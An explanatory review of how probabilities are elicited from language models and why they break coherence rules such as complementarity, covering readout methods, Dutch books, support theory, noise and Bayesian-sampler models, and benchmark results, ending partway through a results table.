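# Syntactic artifacts in the probabilities language models assign to logically related statements

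## How a probability is obtained from a language model and what coherence requires

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers, companies and forecasters also use them to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that an election goes a certain way or that a document supports a claim. Probability theory requires that if a statement has a probability of 70%, its negation has a probability of 30%, and that two sentences describing the same event have the same probability. Language models often break these conditions, partly because the probabilities they give depend on whether a sentence contains a "not", whether it lists alternatives, and the order in which it names them.

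Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, put forecasting questions to Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro in separate conversations. The model gave a blockade of Taiwan a 35% chance and its negation 88%, for a total of 123%. Suppose a shipping company diverts its cargo once the risk of a blockade passes 20%. It would divert its ships if its analyst asked whether a blockade will happen, but not if the analyst asked whether a blockade will fail to happen, because the 88% answer implies a risk of only 12%. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, describe the same danger in automated systems that flag a claim or hand a case to a human as soon as the probability of "yes" crosses a threshold.

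### The probability of a string and the probability of an event

The probabilities that a language model computes directly are probabilities of text. For a string of tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ the model multiplies the probability of each token given the ones before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ given w₁) × … × P(wₙ given w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The product of a string's token probabilities depends on more than whether the string is true. "Paris is the capital of France" is certain, but the string is very improbable because a writer could have written countless other sentences instead. Extra words and rare words also lower the product. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) attributes a string's probability to its message and its grammaticality, and describes how linguists compare nearly identical sentences to control for length and word frequency. This helps little with a statement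 and its negation, because the negation usually has an extra word. The two probabilities also need not sum to one, since the strings share the total with every other string in the language.

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) explain the gap using a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues the sentence "The coin landed on" imitates what people write, and people may write "heads" more or less often than this coin lands heads. A model instructed to predict the next toss should always answer "heads", because that yields the most correct answers, so the ideal probability of the word "heads" is 100%. The model should output 60% only when asked to report the chance of heads. Written text is also a skewed record of events. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

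Wagner and Abend conclude that the sound method is to have the model write the probability down. They concede that the written numbers are often poor, but they regard this as a weakness that better training can fix, whereas token probabilities measure a different quantity. Their argument is about what the numbers ought to mean, so token probabilities could still carry information about truth. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which they did.

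### Readouts

A readout is a procedure that turns a model's output or internal state into a probability for a statement. The resulting number is an elicited credence, whether or not the model has beliefs.

The first-token probability is the readout closest to the machinery. Li and colleagues end each question with "Answer with one word: yes or no", collect the 100 most likely next tokens, add up those that amount to "yes" whatever their capitals and spacing, do the same for "no", and compute

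P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If "Yes" gets 0.30, "yes" 0.12, "No" 0.50 and "no" 0.05, the probability of yes is 0.42 / 0.97, or 0.43. The denominator shows how much of the model's output the readout captured. Its median was 0.968 for Qwen3.8-27B, the open model tested. But on questions of the form "is the label either X or Y?", 29.8% of the readouts captured less than 0.8, so the wording of a question can affect the quality of the measurement as well as its result. A similar readout first has the model answer an open question, then asks it whether that answer is true or false and takes P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) uses another variant, in which the model writes two to four sentences of reasoning before the yes-or-no cue, so the probability depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

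Probability assigned to words outside the list of answers can distort the readout. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed that different words for one thing, such as "computer" and "PC", split the probability that belongs to their common meaning. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this loss by subtracting the probability of each listed word from the total probability of all its synonyms, then summing the differences. It also notes that the top answer stays the same if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers, but the readout can still give the wrong probability for that answer. If "Yes" has 0.40, "No" 0.30 and "Unlikely" 0.30, a readout that counts only "Yes" and "No" gives 0.57 for yes, although the model puts 60% of its probability on "No" and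 "Unlikely".

Some models also favour one answer word whatever the question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a bias towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models were strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". Such a bias is enough to make coherent probabilities incoherent. Suppose that a model's underlying probabilities for a statement and its negation are 0.7 and 0.3, and that a bias against the word "yes" subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds of each, where log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). The measured probabilities are then about 0.59 and 0.21, which sum to about 0.8 instead of 1.

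Negative questions add another problem, because in English a "no" in reply to "Isn't it raining?" can be hard to interpret. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compared the "yes" or "no" that opened each reply with the judgment in the sentence that followed. The two disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and in 31.3% of replies to negative ones. A first-token readout would record only the opening word and omit the judgment that corrects it. For this reason, Li and colleagues ask "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of "Is the label not X?".

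Token probabilities also depend on the surrounding prompt, so a probability reported without its prompt is incomplete. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, using five open models and four question sets. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, and most of the change in scores came from the instruction in the prompt.

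Many commercial models do not disclose token probabilities, so researchers have to use the verbalized probability, which is the number the model writes when asked for one. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked for a confidence between 0% and 100%, generated five replies and averaged them. Their prompt invites the model to "err on the side of caution" and give moderate figures when unsure, so some of the moderation in the results comes from the prompt. Verbalized numbers are also coarse. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 960 replies contained only eight distinct values, and two of them, 0.05 and 0.95, made up 70% of the replies. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) points out that a model that uses few values must make some errors however consistent it is. For example, if a model writes only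 multiples of 5% and gives three equally likely alternatives the same probability, the closest totals it can reach are 90% and 105%.

Freedman and Toni reduced the coarseness with a mixed method that averages the numbers the model might write, weighting each by its token probability. In their example, the model gives "95" a probability of 0.803, "90" a probability of 0.179, and small probabilities to 98, 85 and 80, for an average of 94. The method failed on the smaller open models, whose likely next tokens were not all numbers.

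A third approach is to count how often a model gives each answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, put each question to a model 16 times, discarded refusals, grouped replies with the same meaning, and took each group's share of the replies as the probability of that answer. Grouping by meaning removes the competition between synonyms. The method assumes, as Matta and colleagues state, that the frequency with which a model produces an answer equals its credence in that answer. The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are, gives reason to doubt this because it changes the frequencies. At the temperature of 0.5 they used, a model that chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 will produce the first about 69% of the time, and at temperature zero it will always produce the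 first. Sixteen replies also give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.12 for a frequency near one half. The shares sum to one by construction, so that total is not evidence of coherence.

A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, rather than its output, as it processes a statement. It multiplies the activations by a set of weights and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually choose the weights so that the classifier separates known truths from known falsehoods, but the result can then depend on anything that correlates with truth in the training examples, including the wording. Some probes need no labels because, as Li and colleagues mention, they are trained to give a statement and its negation values that sum to 1. Since this training pushes the probe to follow the negation rule, its success on that rule is little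 evidence about the model itself.

### The rules of coherence

A set of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. Such a distribution gives every possible outcome a weight of zero or more, with the weights summing to one, and the probability of a statement is the total weight of the outcomes in which it is true.

Suppose a central bank may raise interest rates only in March, only in June, in both months or in neither. These four cases form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true. In this example, their weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. The probability of a rise in March is then 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the probability of a rise in June is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Every rule below follows from the weights.

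| Rule | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | March 0.4, not March 0.6 |
| Equivalence | P(A) = P(B) if A and B are true in the same cases | "March and June" 0.3, "June and March" 0.3 |
| Monotonicity | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | March 0.4 ≤ "March or June" 0.6 |
| Bounds on "and" | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | 0 ≤ 0.3 ≤ 0.4 |
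| Bounds on "or" | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) | 0.5 ≤ 0.6 ≤ 0.9 |
| Link between "and" and "or" | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.6 + 0.3 |
| Additivity over a partition | P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) = 1 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1 |
| Product rule | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns conditions like these into consistency checks, each pairing a set of related questions with the condition their probabilities must meet. A model can pass some checks and fail others. If it gives 0.8 to "March or June" and leaves the other numbers unchanged, both sets of bounds still hold, but 0.4 + 0.5 no longer equals 0.8 + 0.3. A check can also be stricter than logic requires. Freedman and Toni require a more specific claim to receive a strictly lower probability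 than the general one, reasoning that in their pairs the general claim could always be true while the specific one is false. Logic alone permits the two probabilities to be equal, and a readout with few possible values will produce such ties.

A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explains why credences should obey these rules. Imagine a contract that pays $1 if a statement is true and nothing otherwise. Filbry and colleagues adopt de Finetti's assumption that someone with credence q in the statement will buy the contract for up to q dollars or sell it for q dollars or more. A buyer with Gemini's credences for Taiwan would pay $0.35 for the blockade contract and $0.88 for the contract on its negation. Exactly one of the two pays out, so the buyer loses $0.23 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and by de Finetti's theorem one exists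 exactly when the credences are incoherent.

If the credences come from a probability distribution, then every bet at those prices has an average gain of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can win in every case. Conversely, if the credences are incoherent, some combination of bets wins in every case, which can be shown geometrically. Each way things could turn out corresponds to a row of ones and zeros showing which statements are true. The coherent sets of credences are the weighted averages of these rows, and together they fill a solid with flat faces. An incoherent set is a point outside the solid, so a plane can separate it from the solid, and the coefficients of the plane give the stakes of the winning bets.

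The theorem applies to any collection of numbers, so it matters which numbers an experimenter collects. Filbry and colleagues distinguish asking questions in separate conversations from asking them in a single one. Separate conversations test whether independent answers fit one probability distribution. In a single conversation, the model can read its earlier answers, so it can give a negation the right probability just by subtracting the original statement's probability from 1.

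### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Unlike coherence, which compares a model's probabilities with each other, calibration compares them with outcomes. If a forecaster is calibrated, then about 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 70%, for example, turn out to be true. Matta and colleagues show that a forecaster that always states its overall rate of correct answers has zero calibration error, even though its forecasts don't distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

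A forecaster that answers 50% to everything does well on many coherence tests. It satisfies complementarity, and it passes every paraphrase check because it ignores wording. It passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use, and fails where a rule adds up exclusive parts or multiplies by a conditional probability. In the bank example, it gives 0.5 to a rise in March, 0.5 to a rise in June but not March, and 0.5 to a rise in either month, when the third number should be the sum of the other two. By the product rule, the probability of rises in both months should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but it gives 0.5. A test with only negations and paraphrases would give this forecaster a perfect score even though its answers carry no information.

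Full coherence does not guarantee knowledge either. Someone who is certain that the bank will raise rates in both months gives every statement a probability of 0 or 1, breaks no rule, and is completely wrong if rates never move. Li and colleagues describe a classifier with three possible labels that gives every label a probability of 1/3 and every "not this label" a probability of 2/3. It satisfies all their checks but gives no information about the item being classified.

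Extreme answers can also pass a coherence check by accident. When Matta and colleagues asked a reasoning model from the Qwen family to state its confidence in its own answers, nearly all the numbers were close to 1. The product rule then seemed to hold, with an average deviation of only 0.060, because 1 × 1 is 1. On a set of factual questions, the same readout had a calibration error of 0.778. It also failed badly on additivity. Over 16 attempts at a question, the model produced several incompatible answers and gave each a confidence near 1, so their sum differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

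Still, incoherence reduces accuracy. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. Li and colleagues cite the result that, under such scores, for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. For Taiwan, subtracting half the excess over 1 from each probability turns 0.35 and 0.88 into 0.235 and 0.765. If the blockade happens, the score improves from 0.598 to 0.585. If it does not, the score improves from 0.068 to 0.055. The gain is small and the same in both cases, and the correction does not help determine whether the true risk is nearer 12% or 35%.

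### Syntactic artifacts

A syntactic artifact is a change in elicited credence that comes from a statement's form, where logic requires no change or a different one. Credence should stay the same when a statement is paraphrased, when the two halves of an "and" are swapped, or when "not X" is replaced by a list of all the other possibilities. Filbry and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Pro gave 3% to one description of an event and 10% to an equivalent one, which suggests that its credence depended on how the event was described.

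Other changes of form must change the probability, and by a definite rule. Negating a statement changes its probability from p to 1 − p. Adding an alternative with "or" can never lower the probability, and if the alternative is incompatible with the original statement, it raises the total by exactly the probability of the alternative. With these changes, an artifact can occur because the model's probability changes too little. A model that gives 70% to a statement should give 30% to its negation, so if it gives the negation 70% too, it is off by 40 points.

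Li and colleagues test both kinds of requirement on the same item. They give the model a pair of sentences and three possible labels for whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. They then ask whether the label is "entailment", whether it is not "entailment", and whether it is either of the other two. The last two questions must receive the same probability, and each must sum to 1 with the first. Over 100 sentence pairs, the first-token probability from Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.11 for "entailment" and 0.42 for "not entailment". These averages sum to 0.53, but they should sum to 1 whichever sentence pairs are used, since the label either is "entailment" or is not.

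Matta and colleagues observe that such a violation shows only that at least one of two assumptions is false, that the model's underlying credences are coherent or that the readout reports them faithfully. They propose to separate the two by testing the readout on paraphrases, and they attribute the incoherence to the model if rewording leaves the probabilities steady and the rules still fail. That conclusion does not follow for negation, because a fixed bias against the word "yes" passes the paraphrase test by shifting every paraphrase by the same amount. The same bias lowers the probabilities of both a statement and its negation, as with the 0.59 and 0.21 above. To rule it out, an experimenter has to vary the readout as well as the wording.

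## Theories of why wording changes a probability

A bias towards one answer word can make the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to less than 100%. It does not explain why Gemini-2.5-Pro, which wrote its probabilities as numbers, gave a total of 123% to a blockade happening and not happening. Some researchers argue that incoherence follows from the way language models produce text. Others draw on the psychology of human judgment, since people's probabilities are incoherent too. Rival theories in that field predict which rules of probability people will break and by how much.

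### Arguments from next-word prediction

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a system built to predict the next word must be incoherent when it writes down probabilities. The argument has four premises:

- The token probabilities are "semantically coherent", which means that they depend only on what a question means. For example, the probability of "yes" after "Is A true?" equals the probability of "no" after "Is A not true?".
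- The model is uncertain which number is the right answer, so it spreads its token probability over several numbers.
- The model's answer is either the most probable number or a random draw.
- Each question comes in a separate conversation.

In Goldstein's example, A and B cannot both be true, and the model divides its confidence among three coherent hypotheses about how likely A and B are.

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
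|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

A model that always writes the most probable answer will write 30% for A and 40% for B, since each of these answers has a token probability of 0.4 and the other answers have 0.3 each. Two hypotheses give "A or B" a probability of 30%, so that answer has a token probability of 0.6. The model therefore writes 30% for "A or B", where coherence requires 70%. If it trades contracts that pay $100 if the statement is true, it can buy A for $30 and B for $40, sell "A or B" for $30, and lose $40 whatever happens.

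A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses. That gives A a probability of 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%, B 25%, and "A or B" 46%, the sum of the two. An average of coherent hypotheses is coherent, so the incoherence in this example comes entirely from how the model selects its answer. Both Freedman and Toni's mixed readout, which weights each number by its token probability, and the mean of many random draws would recover these averages. Goldstein replies that token probabilities are not beliefs, because beliefs combine with desires to produce coherent action, and a model's actions are the answers it writes.

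The proof is also narrower than the paper's title. It requires the leading hypothesis to have a weight below one half, and the other hypotheses to agree about "A or B" while disagreeing about A and B. If one coherent hypothesis had more than half the weight, it would determine the most probable answer to every question, so the answers would be coherent. The proof therefore shows that a sufficiently uncertain model will answer some questions incoherently, but not how many. Real models also violate semantic coherence, as Qwen3.8-27B's answers about "entailment" and "not entailment" showed. Goldstein accepts that the result is then conditional: unless a model is nearly certain what to write, its written answers can be coherent only if its token probabilities violate semantic coherence.

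The exception for near-certainty matters for models that reason before they write a number. Goldstein considers a model that resolves its uncertainty internally and then puts all its token probability on one answer. He objects that training on varied text penalises such extreme predictions. But a reasoning model can write out the averaging, and after "0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 =", the accurate prediction is 21 with near-certainty, so text prediction favours an extreme token probability there. Developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers rather than resemblance to text. The uncertainty then moves into the reasoning, which may include different considerations and weight them differently in separate conversations. The model's answers may therefore still conflict, but the argument no longer shows that they must. *Latent Coherence* (2026),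 which separates noise from persistent incoherence in seven current models, found no association between the length of the reasoning and coherence.

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) proves that a probability distribution over strings cannot also be a distribution over what the strings mean. Every logical truth, such as "it is not the case that it is both raining and not raining", must have a probability of 1. There are infinitely many logical truths, but a distribution over strings can give a probability of 1 to only one string. The proof is correct, but it does not apply to elicited credences. A first-token readout compares "yes" with "no" after each question separately, so it can give "yes" a probability near 1 for every logical truth.

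Asher and Bhar also argue that a long enough chain of reasoning will certainly contain a logical error, because the probability of the chain shrinks with every step. If each step has a probability of 0.99, a chain of 100 steps has a probability of about 0.37. However, this is the probability of one exact wording, and the other 0.63 includes valid arguments that are worded differently. Errors become inevitable only if each step has some minimum risk of a real mistake that later steps do not repair.

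Asher and Bhar argue that a language model treats "not" as one more token, blending its representation with those of the other words. In logic, negation turns a probability p into 1 − p, but blending doesn't guarantee that result. They therefore use a model trained on sentences without negation to assign a probability to the positive sentence, and a fixed rule subtracts that probability from 1 to get the probability of the negation. The two probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the model has learned about "not". In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, this method raised accuracy by 13% on one dataset and 91% on another.

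### Support theory

These arguments imply that models can be incoherent, but they do not predict whether a list of alternatives will receive too much probability or too little. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler introduced in *Support Theory* (1994), does make such a prediction for people. Its central idea is that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which represents the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is

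s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, illustrate the theory with the statement "Joe will fly to Miami this year". Unpacking it into "Joe will fly to Miami for business or for pleasure" may remind people of a possibility they had neglected, or make it more vivid, so support rises. Judging the two parts separately raises the total further:

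s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Suppose three equally strong candidates, X, Y and Z, are running for office, and each has a support of 1. "Someone other than X" might have a support of only 1.6, because people do not think of Y and Z individually, while "Y or Z" might have 1.8. X's probability of winning is then 1 / 2.6, or 0.38. The same holds for Y and Z, so the three probabilities sum to 1.15. The probability that someone other than X wins is 1.6 / 2.6, or 0.62, but it rises to 1.8 / 2.8, or 0.64, when the question names Y and Z. Complementarity still holds, because the probabilities of X and "someone other than X" are shares of the same total support.

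Some experiments fit the theory well. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced staff of large accounting firms judged a hypothesis about a client more than twice as likely when it was unpacked into four hypotheses that were together equivalent to it. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reviews an experiment in which people judged death by homicide less likely than death by homicide committed by an acquaintance or a stranger.

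Other experiments contradict support theory. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that naming typical examples of a category did not change its judged probability, and that naming atypical ones lowered it. *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz) describes conditions in which people's probabilities for a partition sum to less than 1. Complementarity may also have a simpler explanation. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* (2023) attributes it to the number scale, since people who answer 30% know that this leaves 70% for the alternative, whether or not their feelings of certainty balance in the same way. If language models behave similarly, verbalized probabilities should satisfy complementarity better than first-token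 probabilities, which do not use a number scale. Li and colleagues have tested two of support theory's predictions on current models.

### Probability theory plus noise

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people do follow probability theory but that random errors distort their answers. Imagine someone who estimates the chance of rain by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones. Each time, there is a small probability d that the person misreads the memory, taking a rainy day for a dry one or a dry day for a rainy one. If the true proportion of rainy days is P, the person correctly counts a share 1 − d of them and wrongly adds a share d of the dry days. The expected answer is

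(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

With d = 0.1, a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.18 on average, 0.9 becomes 0.82, and 0.5 stays the same. When an event is rare, the errors do not cancel because the person has many more chances to wrongly count a day without the event than to miss a day with it.

From this formula, Costello and Watts derive which rules will hold on average. For a statement and its negation, the expected answers are (1 − 2d)P + d and (1 − 2d)(1 − P) + d. Their sum is

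(1 − 2d) + 2d = 1,

so complementarity holds. For n exclusive alternatives, one of which must be true, the underlying probabilities sum to 1 and each answer adds another d, for a total of

(1 − 2d) + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d.

With d = 0.1, three alternatives sum to 1.1 on average and five sum to 1.3.

Other rules can be written as identities, which are sums and differences of probabilities that must equal zero. When the expected answers are put into an identity, the underlying probabilities cancel, leaving d for each added term minus d for each subtracted term. For example, if d = 0.1 and the underlying probability that the central bank raises rates in March is 0.40, the expected answer is 0.42. The probability of a rise in June stays at 0.50, while the probability of a rise in both months goes from 0.30 to 0.34, in at least one month from 0.60 to 0.58, in March only from 0.10 to 0.18, in June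 only from 0.20 to 0.26, and in neither month from 0.40 to 0.42.

| Check | Expected answers | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| March + not March − 1 | 0.42 + 0.58 − 1 | 0 |
| March + June − both − either | 0.42 + 0.50 − 0.34 − 0.58 | 0 |
| March + June only − either | 0.42 + 0.26 − 0.58 | 0.1 = d |
| March only + June only + both − either | 0.18 + 0.26 + 0.34 − 0.58 | 0.2 = 2d |
| March only + June only + both + neither − 1 | 0.18 + 0.26 + 0.34 + 0.42 − 1 | 0.2 = 2d |

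These deviations are systematic even though every error is random. Averaging a thousand answers to each question removes the scatter but leaves the deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. So incoherence that remains after averaging does not prove that the underlying probabilities are incoherent, because noise at an earlier stage can also produce it.

Costello and Watts tested the theory on people's probability estimates for weather in Ireland. In their first experiment, 83 participants estimated the probabilities of 12 pairs of events, such as "cloudy" and "cold", and of their combinations, such as "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". The identity in the second row of the table should average zero, and it averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. Yet in 49% of cases the participants committed the conjunction fallacy, giving "A and B" a higher probability than one of its parts. The theory attributes such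 fallacies to random variation, which will often reverse the order of two answers when their expected values are close together.

In a second experiment, with 66 participants, the identities with one surplus added term deviated by similar amounts, and those with two deviated by about twice as much. Participants with larger deviations also tended to commit more conjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.57. The balanced identities fit the pattern less well, since two of them averaged −3.90 and 3.82 and came to almost exactly zero only when pooled.

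The complementarity result assumes that both kinds of misreading are equally common. If people miss real instances at rate a and count false ones at rate b, the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1 + b − a. The average total of 0.53 that Li and colleagues obtained from Qwen3.8-27B would require a to exceed b by 0.47. A bias against the word "yes" can produce that total, but support theory and symmetric noise cannot.

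### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, arrive at the same formula without assuming any misreading. Their example is a fairground game in which players throw balls at a coconut. A player who wants to know the chance of success remembers or imagines N throws and counts the successes, S. With only a few throws, the ratio S/N is too extreme, since one imagined hit would make success certain. The player therefore combines the count with a prior, which is an assumption about how common different probabilities are before any evidence comes in. The prior in this theory works like β extra successes and β extra failures, so the estimate is

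(S + β) / (N + 2β).

Suppose that β is 1 and the player imagines a single throw, which hits the coconut and knocks it off. "Hit" then receives a probability of 2/3, "hit and knocked off" 2/3, and "hit but not knocked off" 1/3. The last two should sum to the first, but they sum to 1. Over many sets of imagined throws, the expected estimate is

(N / (N + 2β)) × P + β / (N + 2β),

which is the noise formula with d = β / (N + 2β). Eight samples and a β of 1 give d = 0.1, so the sampler reproduces every number in the table for the central bank. But here the pull towards 0.5 is a sensible correction for having few samples. It makes the estimates more accurate on average if the prior is reasonable, and incoherence is the price.

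The Bayesian sampler and the noise model have matching formulas for average judgments of single events, "and" statements and "or" statements, so conditional probabilities are a better way to distinguish them. In the noise model, a person judges the chance of A given B by dividing one noisy count by another. In the Bayesian sampler, the person applies the same correction as for any other question.

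The theories also differ on unpacking. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the parts named in a question influence which examples come to mind. Replacing "a lawyer" with "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer" can raise the judged probability if the named kinds help people think of examples, and lower it if they make people search for rare ones. This fits the finding that naming atypical examples lowers judgments, which support theory cannot explain. In the simplest noise model, a list has no effect if it describes the same event. In a later version, "or" statements are noisier than simple ones, so a list moves the expected answer closer to 0.5, raising low probabilities and lowering high ones.

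### The first test on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for these patterns in OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and in the 70-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. All four models were current in 2023 and are now several generations old. The researchers told the models to reply with only a number between 0 and 1, so the models could not write out their reasoning first.

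The questions covered 24 pairs of events. Twelve concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The other twelve concerned politics, technology and society, such as whether Britain and Greece would have left the European Union by 2025. For each pair, Zhu and Griffiths asked separately for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A", and "A or B". They ran the models at temperature 0 and at temperature 1, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature 1 they asked every question five times.

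The models' answers were combined into eight identities of the kind Costello and Watts had used. Two have equal numbers of added and subtracted terms, four have one more added term than subtracted terms, and two have two more. In people's answers, the balanced identities average close to zero, and those with two extra added terms deviate about twice as much as those with one. The models' deviations followed the same pattern. In both the GPT and LLaMA families, the larger model deviated less, though no model was fully coherent.

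The repeated answers also varied in a similar way to people's. The variance was highest when the mean was near 0.5 and fell as the mean approached 0 or 1, so a plot of variance against mean looks like an upside-down U. The Bayesian sampler predicts this shape because a sample of imagined cases varies most when successes and failures are equally likely. The curve was lower and wider in the larger models, which in the theory corresponds to more samples and a weaker prior.

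Neither pattern is strong evidence for the theory. Any quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), so the variance must shrink near the ends of the scale whatever process produces the answers. A noise model that draws a limited number of memories predicts the same shape. The deviations in the identities also have many possible causes. If a model's average answer is aP + b, for any numbers a and b, the underlying probabilities cancel as before, and each identity deviates by b times its surplus of added terms. A model that learned from human writing to avoid very low numbers could show this pattern without any sampling or misreading. Zhu and Griffiths note that someone who gave the same answer to every question would produce similar deviations, although the models' answers did vary.

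Zhu and Griffiths propose that next-word prediction amounts to Bayesian inference. De Finetti also proved that if the order of a sequence of observations does not affect its probability, then predicting the next observation is equivalent to inferring a hidden quantity and predicting from that. Zhu and Griffiths treat the probability of the event as the hidden quantity and the prompt as evidence about it. They acknowledge that the condition on order may not strictly hold for the tokens of a text, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ, but suggest it may be a useful approximation at the level of meaning.

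The derivation also assumes that the model truthfully reports the hidden probability, and that its most probable answer is close to the average of its possible answers. In Goldstein's example, the most probable answer for A is 30% and the average is 21%, and that gap causes all of the incoherence. The derivation does not identify anything in a language model that corresponds to the N samples or the prior, and Zhu and Griffiths present the link as a conjecture. Even for people, *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* describes the Bayesian sampler as sufficient to match the data but not as necessary. In a later discussion of the GPT-4 results, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cautions that irrational answers may reflect a question's phrasing or the evaluation method rather than a lack of underlying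 ability.

A test of plain negation would have been more informative. If the average answer is aP + b, the average answers for a statement and its negation sum to a + 2b, which equals 1 only if a = 1 − 2b. The noise model and the Bayesian sampler both require that relation, but an arbitrary distortion of the scale does not. Zhu and Griffiths could not test it because their six questions about each pair included "A and not B" but never "not A" alone.

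## Experiments that ask about a statement and its negation

The simplest test of coherence is to ask for the probabilities of "A" and "not A" separately, because the two answers must sum to 100%. GPT-4o's totals missed 100% by more than 10 points for 59 of 100 claims, while GPT-5's missed it by any amount for at most 7 of 1,659 pairs. Much of this difference probably comes from the information available to each model when it answered.

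### Success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about study, business, daily life, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material before an exam, but finds some topics less familiar than others. One request asks for the probability that the student passes, and a separate request asks for the probability that the student does not pass. The model replies with a whole number from 0 to 100, followed by a sentence or two of reasoning. The score is

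P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, so the score for this scenario is 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama call positive scores optimistic and negative ones pessimistic.

They tested 16 models, asking each question five to ten times. Average scores ranged from +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash to −7.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged −5.1, and the other fourteen models had positive averages, including GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Each average is uncertain by about three points or less either way, so variation between repeats does not explain the pattern. The choice of model accounted for 35% of the variation in scores and the scenario for 24%.

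The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" do not match what the formula measures. With the brackets removed, the score is P(success) + P(failure) − 100, the amount by which the total differs from 100. A model that overrates every success by 10 points and underrates every failure by 10 points is optimistic, but its score is zero. The paper opens with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its score is −15, so it would count as pessimistic, although it may be underrating failure.

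The average answers, which Cho and Koshiyama give for six models from a pilot with five runs, show the problem (small discrepancies come from rounding):

| Model | Average for success | Average for failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
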